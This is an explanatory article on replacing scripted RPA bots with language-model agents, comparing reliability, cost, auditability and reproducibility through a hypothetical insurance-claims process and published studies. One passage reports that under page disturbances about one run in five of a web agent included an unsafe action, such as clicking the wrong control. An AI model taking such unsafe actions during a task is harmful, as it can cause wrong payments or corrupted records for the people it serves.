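# Replacing scripted automation with language model agents in enterprise workflows

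## How scripted bots and language model agents carry out office work

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out office tasks by following a fixed script, often through the same screens a person would use. Each program is called a bot. Banks, insurers and corporate finance departments use bots for routine work such as copying invoice data into an accounting system.

Some firms now give that work to agents instead. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that chooses and carries out actions through other software to complete a task. A bot takes every case through steps that a developer set beforehand, whereas an agent chooses the steps as it works and may handle the same case differently on a second attempt. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) compares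 ten agent platforms at a global bank and places bots and agents on one continuum, ordered by how much of a task the system decides at run time.

A hypothetical insurer handles 10,000 windscreen-repair claims a month. For each claim, a garage replaces a cracked windscreen and sends the insurer an invoice. The claims process reads the invoice, matches it to a policy and checks that the policy covers the repair. It pays the garage if the total is $1,000 or less and refers anything larger to a claims handler. Passing a case to a person is called an escalation. A run is one execution of the process on one claim, from invoice to final decision.

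### A bot's run on one claim

Claim 4417 is an ordinary one: a $640 invoice with a legible policy number. The bot handles it like this.

1. A timer starts the bot every ten minutes. It takes claim 4417 from the top of a queue and opens the invoice.
2. It copies the text at the places on the page that the developer marked for this invoice layout: policy number, repair date, total.
3. It logs in to the policy system and types the policy number into the search box. It finds the box by a selector, a stored description of a screen element such as its internal name or its position in the page's structure.
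4. It applies if-then rules. If the policy was active on the repair date, and glass cover is "yes", and the total is at most $1,000, pay. If only the last condition fails, refer the claim to a handler.
5. It enters $640 in the payment screen, confirms, and copies the payment reference.
6. It writes each step to a log with the time and marks the claim as done.

If a step fails, for example because the search finds no policy, the bot records the error, puts the claim in an exception queue for a person to review, and moves on to the next claim. If the policy screen is redesigned, every claim can end up in that queue because the stored selectors no longer match anything. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) repeats a well-known description by the process researcher Wil van der Aalst and colleagues, who called RPA "surface-level" automation, which operates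 the screens without understanding the logic behind them.

Real bots have the same parts, with more fallbacks. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) describe a bot they built to fetch mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a Brazilian laboratory's web portal. It reads a queue of patients from a spreadsheet, logs in once, searches for each name and filters the exams by date and keyword. A second rule then scans the opened document, because letters for pre-operative procedures have similar names. The bot tries four methods of saving the report, in a fixed order, until one works.

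### An agent's run on the same claim

A language model can only produce text, and the software around it carries out the actions (Weber, 2026, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*). The software sends the model a prompt containing the instruction, the current state of the case and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a request to use one tool with particular arguments. The software, which holds the passwords, carries out the request and adds the result to the next prompt. A request, its arguments and its result together make up a tool call. The cycle, known in the literature as the reason-and-act loop, repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete.

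The insurer might give the agent a page of plain English with the same rules as the script, and five tools that let it read an invoice, find a policy, look up cover, make a payment and refer a claim to a handler. A run on claim 4417 could go as follows.

1. The model reads the instruction and the claim number, and calls the invoice tool. The whole text of the invoice comes back.
2. It picks out the policy number and calls the policy search. The customer's record comes back.
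3. It calls the cover lookup with the policy and the repair date. Active, glass included.
4. It calls the payment tool with $640 and the garage's account. A payment reference comes back.
5. It writes a short closing statement and requests no further tool, which ends the run.

A run's path is its ordered sequence of tool calls, with their arguments and results. A second run on claim 4417 might take a different path, such as searching by number plate first or looking up cover twice, and still pay $640. Occasionally it might reach a different decision, partly because models usually generate text with some randomness.

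If the garage had typed the letter O instead of a zero in the policy number, the bot would find no policy and the claim would go to the exception queue. The agent may well notice the error, search by number plate and pay within minutes. This flexibility is the main reason firms want agents, but it also means the agent can choose the wrong policy, such as one held by another customer with a similar name, and pay just as smoothly.

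The $1,000 limit is a line of code in the bot, but in the agent's instruction it is a sentence, which the model will nearly always, but not always, follow. To make the limit binding, the insurer has to build it into the payment tool as a fixed check, a rule in ordinary code outside the model that can block, change or escalate what an agent proposes.

### One process built both ways

Schulz and colleagues also built an agent for their laboratory portal to do the same job as the scripted bot. The agent received each patient's name, the login details and a sequence of instructions in English. The developers told it to list all the relevant exams first and handle each one once, because agents that choose their own steps tend to fall into loops. Ordinary code applied the date and keyword filters and saved the file. Both systems then processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart, which gave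 456 decisions about whether to download a document.

| | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 451 (98.90%) | 440 (96.49%) |
| Documents wrongly downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Mean time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The accuracy gap deserves little weight today. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. The portal's layout also stayed the same throughout, so the bot never faced the kind of change that usually breaks it. The agent's slowness is harder to fix because it has to wait for the model at every step. At these speeds, processing 10,000 windscreen claims a month would take one bot about 45 hours and one agent about 576, though the insurer could run several agents at once.

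The agent's error count varied more between the two rounds than the bot's. The published percentages correspond to twelve errors for the agent in the first round and four in the second, on the same patients. The bot made two errors in one round and three in the other. A firm that had tried the agent only in the second round would have thought it almost as good as the bot.

### Reproducibility, auditability and failure predictability

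A single accuracy figure hides that kind of swing, and firms have relied on bots for properties that accuracy does not capture.

Reproducibility is the degree to which repeated runs on the same case reach the same decision and follow the same path. If a process is reproducible, a firm can test a type of claim once and know how identical claims will be decided. It can also re-run a disputed claim to see how the payment was decided, provided it can restore the data from that day. An agent's decisions may be reproducible while its paths are much less so. Whether that matters depends on the process. The garage only cares about the $640, but someone investigating a privacy complaint will want to know why one run opened the customer's earlier claims and another did not.

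Auditability is the ability of an outsider to establish afterwards what was done, on what information and under whose authority. It lets a firm answer a complaint, and lets an accountant rely on an internal control, which is a procedure for preventing or detecting errors in the firm's operations and accounts. When a scripted bot pays an invoice, much of this evidence is available with little extra work, because the invoice, the log and the version of the script in force that day together explain the payment. An agent's log can also list every tool call, but no line of script explains why the agent chose one call over another, so the firm has to keep more records.

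Bots and agents also differ in failure predictability, meaning whether one can say in advance which cases will go wrong, how, how often, and whether anyone will notice. The insurer can predict some of the bot's failures from its script. An invoice in a layout the script doesn't cover will end up in the exception queue, and if 3% of invoices are like that, the insurer needs people to handle 300 claims a month. Nobody can predict an agent's failures from its instruction in the same way, so the insurer has to estimate them from trials.

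Reproducibility and auditability do not depend on each other. If an insurer switches off its bot's log, the bot's runs stay reproducible, but no auditor can reconstruct them. An auditor can follow an agent's run from a complete record of its tool calls, even if nobody could repeat the run.

A bot is deterministic, meaning it gives the same output every time for the same input and system state, but that output may be wrong every time. Schulz and colleagues went through the logs of the laboratory study and traced all five of the bot's wrong downloads to its script. The portal shows documents in frames (pages embedded within a page), and the script chose the largest frame available, which was sometimes the wrong one or had not finished loading. They corrected the rule and saw no more such errors in later tests. Because the output also depends on system state, an identical script can make two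 errors one week and three the next if a page loads more slowly, which is probably what happened.

The windscreen bot could fail in a worse way. If a garage redesigns its invoice so that the subtotal before tax appears where the total used to be, the bot reads a $1,080 invoice as $990 and pays that amount without referring the claim to a handler. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that raises no error and looks normal. Because the bot is deterministic, it repeats the mistake on every such invoice from that garage, so once somebody notices, a search for the garage's invoices since the redesign finds every affected claim.

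### From screen scripts to agents

Programs that read and type into other programs' screens existed before the name RPA. The companies that built a business on them were founded in the early 2000s: Blue Prism in Britain (2001), Automation Anywhere in California (2003) and UiPath in Bucharest (2005). Widespread adoption came later, in shared-services organisations, which handle finance, personnel and similar work for a whole corporate group. *Shared Services Poised for Next-Level Robotics* (George, 2018), an article for the research firm Gartner, reports that fewer than 40% of these organisations had worked with such software around 2015 and over 90% used RPA three years later.

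Those bots needed structured data, so they couldn't read a scanned invoice, which is an image. Vendors therefore added AI for reading documents. They began with optical character recognition, which turns an image into text, and later added trained models that can find the total wherever it appears on the page. In the windscreen process, this AI replaces step 2 of the bot's run and leaves the rest of the script unchanged. By 2025 such tools were ordinary. The foreword to SSON's *The State of Intelligent Automation 2025* (2025), a report for shared-services managers, calls RPA and character recognition "commoditized" and compares them to plumbing.

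*ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "agentic process automation." Ye and colleagues objected that people still had to design each RPA workflow by hand and that fixed rules could not cover steps that call for judgment. Their system had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write the workflow as Python code and place agents inside it only where needed to process data or choose a branch. In their demonstration, the workflow read a spreadsheet of a company's business lines, and an agent judged whether each line served consumers or other businesses. For consumer lines, ordinary code posted the profit figure to a chat channel. For the others, a second agent wrote the responsible manager an email with suggestions. This single case, reported without error rates, showed that the approach could work but gave little evidence of how reliably. The proposal kept most of the process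 in a script, and Ye and colleagues considered agents on their own flexible but inefficient.

RPA vendors have since built agents into their own products. Weber describes established platforms that now offer ready-made blocks for calling an agent alongside the scripted blocks of a workflow. An event or a schedule starts the workflow, which runs unattended, sometimes with checkpoints where a person inspects intermediate results. SS&C Blue Prism launched a platform for coordinating agents, bots and people in April 2026. UiPath (2026) told investors that its agent products were "moving from pilot to production" a year after their general release. The company attributed only $200 million of its $1.853 billion in annual recurring revenue at the end of January 2026 to AI products, which include document reading as well as agents, as Parameter (2026) reported. Total recurring revenue had reached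 $1.998 billion by the end of October, according to Dina (2026), in *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs ‘exactness, governance, and trust’*, so customers are not abandoning UiPath, which is best known for bots.

Agents are spreading fastest in large firms. In McKinsey's yearly survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before, while smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). That counts agents of every kind, including those that write software, so the share that has replaced bots with agents must be lower. Across the US economy, only 18% of firms used any AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026 (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census Bureau working paper, 2026). The nearest comparison for shared services comes from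 SSON in 2025, when 95% of organisations had some form of intelligent automation, a category that includes RPA, and 12% of those polled at a webinar said they were using agents.

Many of these systems combine scripts with language models. In most of the enterprise deployments that Ali and colleagues saw, people had fixed the control flow in advance and a model filled in particular steps. They recommend using the least autonomy that reliably gets the job done. For the windscreen insurer, that might mean an agent that reads awkward invoices and a script that does everything after that.

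## Choosing which steps to give to an agent

Most office processes contain some steps that suit a script and others that don't, so it makes more sense to choose between a script and an agent for each step than for the whole process. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* presents a method for IT operations in financial services that classifies each task as deterministic, probabilistic or heuristic (a matter of judgment). The method also uses a four-level scale instead of the old yes-or-no question of whether a firm can automate a task, because a language model can attempt tasks that no script could, with varying success.

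Firms should remove some steps altogether. Forrester's *Automation Builders, Beware! Don’t Repeat The RPA Mistakes With Agentic Automation* advises firms to look at the underlying problem first, because the answer may be an agent, a bot, a better process or an API (a direct connection between two programs). For example, if garages entered their windscreen claims in a web form, the insurer would no longer need a step for reading invoices.

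### Five questions about each step

For the steps that remain, the firm can ask five questions.

1. Are the inputs structured? A policy number in a database field is structured. A photographed invoice is not, and something has to turn it into fields before a script can use it.
2. Can the firm write the rule down? One test is to give two experienced handlers the written rule and the same 50 cases. If they disagree often, or keep asking what the rule means, a developer can't script it either.
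3. How often do the screens change? This matters only for steps that go through a screen. The bot's own error log shows how many times a redesign stopped it in the past year.
4. How many cases go through the step? High volume spreads the cost of building and repairing a script over more cases. It also multiplies whatever an agent costs per case.
5. Can the firm undo a mistake, and would anyone notice in time to do so?

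Whether a script can do a step at all depends on the step's inputs and rules. If the inputs are structured and the rule is clear, a script should normally do it. If the rule is clear but the input is a scanned page, the script can send the page to a language model and get back the fields it needs. The model reads one document and chooses no steps, so this isn't an agent, and any variation in its output affects only that reading. An agent is worth its extra cost when the steps themselves differ from case to case. For example, when a claim has no matching policy, the best way to find the policy depends on what else the invoice contains.

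Whether a script would pay for itself then depends on how many cases the step handles and how often its screen changes. If a step has 20 cases a month and its screen changes every few weeks, a script will probably cost more to repair than it saves, so an agent or a person is the better choice. If the firm can't undo a mistake, the model's output needs to pass a fixed check or a person's review before it takes effect, whatever the other answers are.

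For the windscreen process, the answers might look like this.

| Step | Inputs structured? | Rule clear? | Screen | Claims a month | Mistake reversible? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | No | Yes | None | 10,000 | Until payment | Model reads, script checks |
| Find the policy | Yes | Yes | Policy system | 10,000 | Until payment | Script |
| Check the cover | Yes | Yes | Policy system | 10,000 | Until payment | Script |
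| Pay, or refer if over $1,000 | Yes | Yes | Payment system | 10,000 | Often not | Script |
| Clear the exception queue | No | No | Both systems | 300 | Until payment | Agent proposes, handler approves |

The first four steps depend on each other. Misreading an invoice does no harm in itself, but the script will pay whatever total the model passes on. So the script should check that the subtotal and tax add up to the total, and that the policy number exists. The arithmetic check would also catch the silent failure in which a redesigned invoice led the bot to pay $990 instead of $1,080.

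Handling the exception queue is the only step that needs an agent. When a garage has mistyped a policy number, the agent can suggest a match for the handler to approve, so it needs tools for looking up information but not for making payments.

A firm should also consider what a run leaves behind if it stops halfway. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on 28 Windows office workflows, checks failed runs for invalid records, on the grounds that successful demonstrations alone don't show that an agent is ready. In the windscreen process, a run could pay the garage but stop before marking the claim as done, and the next run would pay again. A bot can fail in the same way, so the payment system should refuse a second payment on the same claim number.

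### The case for replacing bots

The usual argument for agents is that bots are expensive to maintain. Rastogi, Zec and Bodiu of Citi Ventures, Citigroup's investment arm, argue in *Computer use agents* that most corporate spending on RPA goes on engineers who repair broken bots, not on software licences, but they give no figures or source. Skyvern, which sells agents, says in *RPA vs AI Agents* (2026) that maintenance takes 30 to 70% of RPA teams' effort, also without a source. Both claims are plausible, but a firm considering a switch should rely on its own repair hours.

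The recorded scripts that programmers use to test websites fail in the same way as bots. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) summarises research on these failures and reports that the scripts mostly break because a page's structure or the descriptions of its elements have changed, and less often because the website has dropped a function. So the business rules in a broken script are usually still right, and the repair is to point it at the right button again. Tools that find the moved button automatically have existed for years, which weakens the argument that only an agent can reduce maintenance.

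The case for agents is stronger for work that nobody would script. Rastogi and colleagues point to processes that were too variable or too low in volume to justify a bot. They also argue that agents can reach decades-old banking systems that have no API by working through the screen. Bots can do this too, so it is a reason to automate those systems but not a reason to prefer an agent.

An agent may also be able to settle some of the exceptions. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) describes a website-testing system whose agent recovered from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a script. The insurer's 300 exceptions are a different kind of error, but if the same rate held, the agent would settle about 200 of them.

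### The case for keeping scripts

People who favour scripts point to repeatability first. Salesforce AI Research calls the unpredictability of agents a "dealbreaker" for critical processes, where one wrong click can break a compliance rule or corrupt a patient's record. Its product records a person doing a task once and replays it the same way every time, using image recognition to find buttons that have moved. Zhao, Liew and colleagues (2026) report in *GPA* that this product succeeded more often than Google's Gemini 3 Pro on long screen tasks and ran ten times faster. Salesforce is promoting a rival to agents, but it also concedes that ordinary RPA scripts are brittle.

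An agent reasons through a task each time it runs, which affects its speed and cost. *AutoRPA* calls this inefficient for repeated tasks, but notes that RPA scripts take a lot of manual work to build and maintain. It proposes a compiled workflow, in which a model writes the script once. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports more reliable repeat runs at lower cost.

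Replacing bots with agents can also recreate the problems that firms had with bots. Forrester warns that firms could end up with an unmanageable number of agents with overlapping functions, poor governance and high running and maintenance costs. Forrester's *Will RPA Platforms Remain Relevant?* adds that RPA platforms have more than a decade of practice in governing large numbers of automations, including handling bots' passwords safely. A firm that moves to agents from a new supplier may have to rebuild those arrangements.

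### UiPath against a computer-use agent

Two studies have run a bot and an agent on the same work. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared UiPath with a trial version of Anthropic's computer-use agent, which looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. The three tasks came from a website where RPA developers practise. Průcha and colleagues planned ten runs of each task on each system and measured development time as the time to the first successful run.

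| Task | Successful runs, bot | Successful runs, agent | Time, bot | Time, agent | Development, bot | Development, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields move | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s | – | 40 min | – |
| Watch a share price and report a fall below $70 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s | 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Extract data from four invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

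The speed differences were statistically significant, but the reliability differences were not. On the invoices, if the two systems were equally reliable, a gap as large as ten successes against six would arise by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.087). With only ten runs each, the agent would have had to fail five times for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test was too small to show either that the agent was less reliable or that the two were equally reliable. Even so, an insurer that saw four failures in ten runs would not put the agent into service.

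On the moving form, which should have been its best task, the agent found the right fields each time the layout changed, but then the session froze, and refreshing it made the agent lose its place. This was a fault in the trial software more than in the model. The bot completed all ten runs on the same form. A bot can cope with changes that its developer expects, as this one did after its developer spent about 15 of the 40 minutes correcting wrongly chosen screen elements.

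The difference in build time, 240 minutes against 15, is the most striking result and the least reliable. One developer built each automation once. While building the invoice bot, the developer spent an hour learning how the text-recognition tool worked and another hour fixing a formatting mistake. Průcha and colleagues write in one place that they deducted such mistakes and in another that the extra hours added to the total, so the 240 minutes may or may not include those two hours. Following a video tutorial for the same task took about an hour.

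Measuring time only up to the first success also favours the agent. After its first successful run, the bot worked every time, whereas the agent failed four times in ten. Most of the work of putting an agent into service is finding out why it fails and preventing those failures, and the 15 minutes include none of that.

Průcha and colleagues concluded that bots were faster, and that agents could be attractive for small automations that run infrequently.

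### The laboratory portal again

Schulz and colleagues ran a more realistic test, comparing a bot and an agent on a real laboratory portal. The bot was more accurate, faster and cheaper. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of downloaded documents that were wanted) and recall (the share of wanted documents that the system downloaded). The bot scored 98.27% and the agent 94.48%.

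The agent was least consistent in recall. In the first round it found 66 of the 71 reports (92.96%), and a week later it found all 71. The bot found all of them both times. For a clinic, a missing report is worse than an unwanted one, because the doctor can see and discard an unwanted report but may not know that a missing one exists.

Schulz and colleagues also report that both systems had a "complete download rate" of 100%, and conclude that the two were equally reliable at completing the work. They define the rate as the share of registered patients for whom the system collected every expected exam. The agent's rate can't be 100% by that definition if it missed five reports in the first round, because at least one of the 65 registered patients would have had an incomplete set. The figure may instead count patients whose run finished without an error. That would hide missed reports, so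 recall is a better measure of reliability.

Schulz and colleagues advise using a bot where a process runs on one portal with a fairly stable screen. Their study supports this, but it used an unchanging portal and a small model, so it provides little evidence about other conditions. They don't know how much of the agent's weakness came from the model.

### Newer models and changing screens

Nobody appears to have published a study that directly compares a bot with an agent on a late-2026 model, or one that tests both on the same redesign. Studies have tested agents alone on changing screens, with mixed results.

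*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested agents on a real redesign of GitLab, a website where programmers manage code. The agents were given 180 tasks on version 15, and the tasks were then moved to versions 16 and 18. Agents that started fresh on the newer versions did better than they had on the old one, but agents that reused procedures they had stored on version 15 had trouble. On version 18, one kind of agent fell from 90 successes to 70, and another from 88 to 62. Like a script, a stored procedure can stop working when the website changes. The insurer's instruction should therefore tell the agent to find the policy by its number, not to click the second box on the left.

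El Hattami and colleagues' own system succeeded about as often with old procedures (111 successes) as without them (110). It stores each step both as code and as an English description. It runs the code if checks on the page pass, and otherwise the model works from the description. On a separate set of 258 hard tasks, this mixture succeeded on 38.4%, against 33.3% with descriptions only and 31.0% with code only. The mixture solved 13 more tasks than descriptions alone, which is modest support for choosing between code and the model at each step.

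Everyday disturbances disrupt agents more than redesigns do. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added pop-ups, slow loading, misleading labels and other nuisances to web tasks. It tested five web agents, four running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, and counted a task as done if at least one of three attempts worked. Completion rates fell by 14% to 43% relative to their original level, and the best agent went from 85.6% to 71.4%. Across all the agents, delays and interruptions did the most damage and changes in appearance the least. Chen and colleagues, who tested stored procedures on 355 tasks, also found that pop-ups blocking the page did more harm than changes to its layout.

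These are recent models, and the three-attempt rule is generous, because the insurer can't let an agent try a payment three times. Wu and colleagues did not test a bot, and an unexpected pop-up will often stop one. The claim then goes to the exception queue, whereas an agent keeps trying. With the disturbances switched on, the share of the Claude agent's runs that avoided unsafe actions fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. Roughly one run in five therefore included an unsafe action, such as clicking the wrong control, which is a good reason not to let an agent use the payment screen.

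*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested small open models on six versions of the same websites, from early web designs to modern ones. One model's success rate varied by up to 19 percentage points between versions when it worked from marked-up screenshots, and by 7 to 8 points when it read the text of the page. The models failed most tasks, so this is weak evidence about current agents, but giving an agent the page's text where possible takes little effort.

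### What each choice costs

At Schulz's prices, 10,000 reports a month would cost about $300 by script and $1,870 by agent. If the agent needed no upkeep, the insurer could spend up to $1,570 a month repairing the script before the agent became cheaper. That would cover about 20 hours of an engineer's time at $80 an hour. At 500 reports a month the gap is only $79, or about one hour, and fixing a single broken selector could take that long.

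The bot's figure of three cents per report is probably too high for large volumes. Schulz and colleagues added up hosting costs, plus model fees for the agent, and divided the total by the number of reports downloaded. The bot cost about twice as much per second of running time as the agent, even though only the agent's costs included model fees. This suggests much of the bot's cost was a fixed charge, which would be smaller per report if the firm spread it over 10,000 reports.

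The agent's cost depends on how much text the model has to process, because providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of agents on an archive of scanned financial records, lists current prices. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, and Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 and $3.75. Suppose a windscreen claim takes five requests to the model, each with 4,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. One claim then costs 5 cents with Sonnet and about 2 cents with Flash, or roughly $500 and $190 for 10,000 claims. Harder work costs far more. In the benchmark's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged $0.62 per attempt and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $1.56.

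The estimate for windscreen claims also assumes that the agent works through its five tools and not through screens. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents on three business software platforms and found that those limited to a fixed set of tools were consistently the cheapest but succeeded least often. On ServiceNow, they had 83 tools but completed only 11.5 to 18.5% of tasks, because many tasks needed an action that no tool offered. The five tools cover the actions that routine windscreen claims need, but some claims in the exception queue will need others.

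Wrong payments could easily exceed all of these sums. If the agent made one more wrong payment per thousand claims than the bot, it would make ten more a month. At $640 each, these would cost the insurer $6,400 a month if it recovered none of the money.

The design in the table keeps the model away from payments and costs little more than the bot alone. Having Sonnet read each invoice in a single request would add about $100 a month to the bot's $300. Sending the 300 exceptions to an agent would add $56 at Schulz's price. Handlers now spend five minutes on each exception, or 25 hours a month. If checking the agent's suggestion took one minute, they would save about 20 of those hours, provided they did check it.

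## Measuring whether an agent repeats itself

To measure how much an agent varies, the insurer has to run it several times on the same claim and count how often the results differ. To interpret that count, the insurer also needs to know which causes of variation the test included.

### Why two runs on the same claim differ

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it scores every token it knows, and the software running it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. In a chat, this sampling mostly changes the wording, but in an agent it may change a search term. The search results go into the next prompt, so a small early difference can change everything after it. If a run makes five requests to the model, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of coming out the same as last time, the whole run repeats only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

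A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model's next token is chosen. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

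The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the graphics processor divides up its sums according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers. When the batch holds one request, two parts of the chip add two numbers each and then combine their subtotals. When it holds four, a single part adds all four numbers in sequence. The results can differ in their last digits, which is enough to reverse the order of two tokens with almost the same score. The text that the insurer gets back can therefore depend on how busy the provider's server is.

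Customers can't set the temperature on many current models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* notes that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer has sampling parameters. According to a post in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) generally don't allow them either.

The provider can also change the model or the software that serves it, sometimes by accident. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a September 2025 report by Anthropic that a wrongly compiled sampling routine, which malfunctioned only at certain batch sizes, had caused random anomalies in Claude's output. The insurer can request an exact model version and log the model name returned with each response. That would reveal a switch to a differently named model, but not a fault like Anthropic's.

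The remaining cause of different results is change in the insurer's own data. If the agent handles claim 4417 today and again next week, the first run's payment will be on record and the customer may have changed the policy in between, so a different decision could be correct.

### What fixed kernels can and cannot do

Kernels are the programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. A batch-invariant kernel divides up its sums the same way whatever the batch size. Using such kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman prompt. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, now offers batch-invariant kernels as an option, and its *batch invariance* page lists the supported processors.

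Batch-invariant kernels are slower than standard ones. In a speed test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for work that took 26 with the standard kernels. Zhao and colleagues report losing up to 74% of serving capacity. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism forces its whole batch onto the slow kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. CoRun avoids part of this slowdown by keeping the fast kernels and padding batches to a constant size while the model writes its answer, which gave 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

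Conditions other than batch size also vary. Servers split long prompts into pieces, and they reuse stored work when a new prompt begins like an earlier one, as happens at every step of an agent's run. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and its rival SGLang under these conditions and compared the models' scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test, and vLLM's two matched in none of the 90 comparisons in which the server split the prompt differently. A mismatch in the last bits may not change the text, but a firm can't assume that a mode that works for one model will work for another.

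All of this requires control of the server, which an insurer that uses Claude or GPT over the internet doesn't have. If it ran an open model itself, it could get exact repetition for an identical prompt on unchanged equipment. Zhao and colleagues exclude other hardware, kernel versions and number formats from their guarantee. Even with fixed kernels, the output could change if the prompt contains the current date or the policy system returns something different.

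### Replaying a frozen case

Whatever model the insurer uses, it therefore has to measure whether the agent repeats itself. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a protocol for this based on replays, which are repeated runs under stated conditions. For the agent that works on the exception queue, the protocol would go roughly like this.

1. Choose past exceptions and write down everything that stays fixed: the model version, the instruction, the tool descriptions, the limit on steps and the sampling settings. These should be the settings that the software really sent. Khatchadourian's own logs recorded a temperature of zero for Claude when the requests had left it out.
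2. Freeze the tools. A copy of the policy system as it stood on one day is safest. A list of stored answers works only until the agent asks for something that isn't on the list, so the test needs a rule for unmatched calls. If the tools can change anything, restore the copy after each run, or the second run will find what the first one did.
3. Run each case *k* times and keep every attempt, including crashes and retries, with all its tool calls.
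4. Compare the runs at each of the levels below.
5. Read the cases that changed.

| Level | Two runs on one exception differ if |
|---|---|
| Decision | they suggest different policies |
| Tool names | only one opens the customer's earlier claims |
| Order | one searches by number plate and then by name, the other the reverse |
| Arguments | both search by name, one for "Jon Smith" and one for "J. Smith" |
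| Results | the same search returns different records |

With frozen tools, the last row should never introduce a difference by itself. A test on live tools mixes changes in the agent with changes in the data. The result may still be useful, but it doesn't isolate whether the agent repeats itself.

An agent's decisions need to be compared separately from its tool calls, because the decision can change while the calls stay the same. In three of 50 cases in Khatchadourian's records, one small model (GPT-OSS 20B) called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but gave different decisions.

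For one case, decision agreement is the share of the *k* runs that gave the most common decision, and path agreement is the share that followed the most common path:

decision agreement = (runs with the most common decision) / *k*

path agreement = (runs with the most common path) / *k*

If the agent suggests the same policy in three runs but searches differently each time, decision agreement is 1 and path agreement is 1/3. The firm averages each measure over its cases. With *k* runs per case, neither measure can fall below 1/*k*, because the most common result occurs at least once.

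### How many repeats

A stricter measure is unanimity, the share of cases on which all *k* runs agree. It depends heavily on *k*, even when the agent's consistency stays the same. Khatchadourian gives the example of a case that gets its usual label 90% of the time and a second label 10% of the time. Three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, and eight runs with probability 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or 43%.

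Decision agreement would barely change in the same example, from an average of 91% with three runs to 90% with eight, because one odd run out of eight lowers agreement by only an eighth. Path agreement is more sensitive to the number of runs if nearly every run takes a different path. It would then fall from 33% with three runs to 12.5% with eight.

Unanimity is harder to achieve over more runs, so two agents are comparable only if each gets the same number of runs. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, local models had eight runs per case and hosted models had three. Qwen 2.5 7B, a local model, was unanimous on all 50 compliance cases, while Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model, did so on 82% of them.

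There is little reason to stop at three runs per claim. Running 100 routine windscreen claims eight times each costs $40 at the 5 cents a run estimated earlier. Exceptions take more steps, but even at 50 cents a run the test would cost $400.

### The July 2026 replays

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared full paths on two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On July 23, 2026, each model ran three times on 100 invented cases. Half were alerts about transactions, which the agent could dismiss, investigate or escalate. The other half were errors in financial data, which it could fix, quarantine or escalate. The requests set no sampling parameters, and the tools always returned the same result for the same arguments.

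Ten of the 600 runs lacked a valid record. Each belonged to a different set of three, so Khatchadourian dropped all ten sets, which left 570 runs in 190 sets.

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreement | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Path agreement, tool names and order only | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Path agreement, with arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

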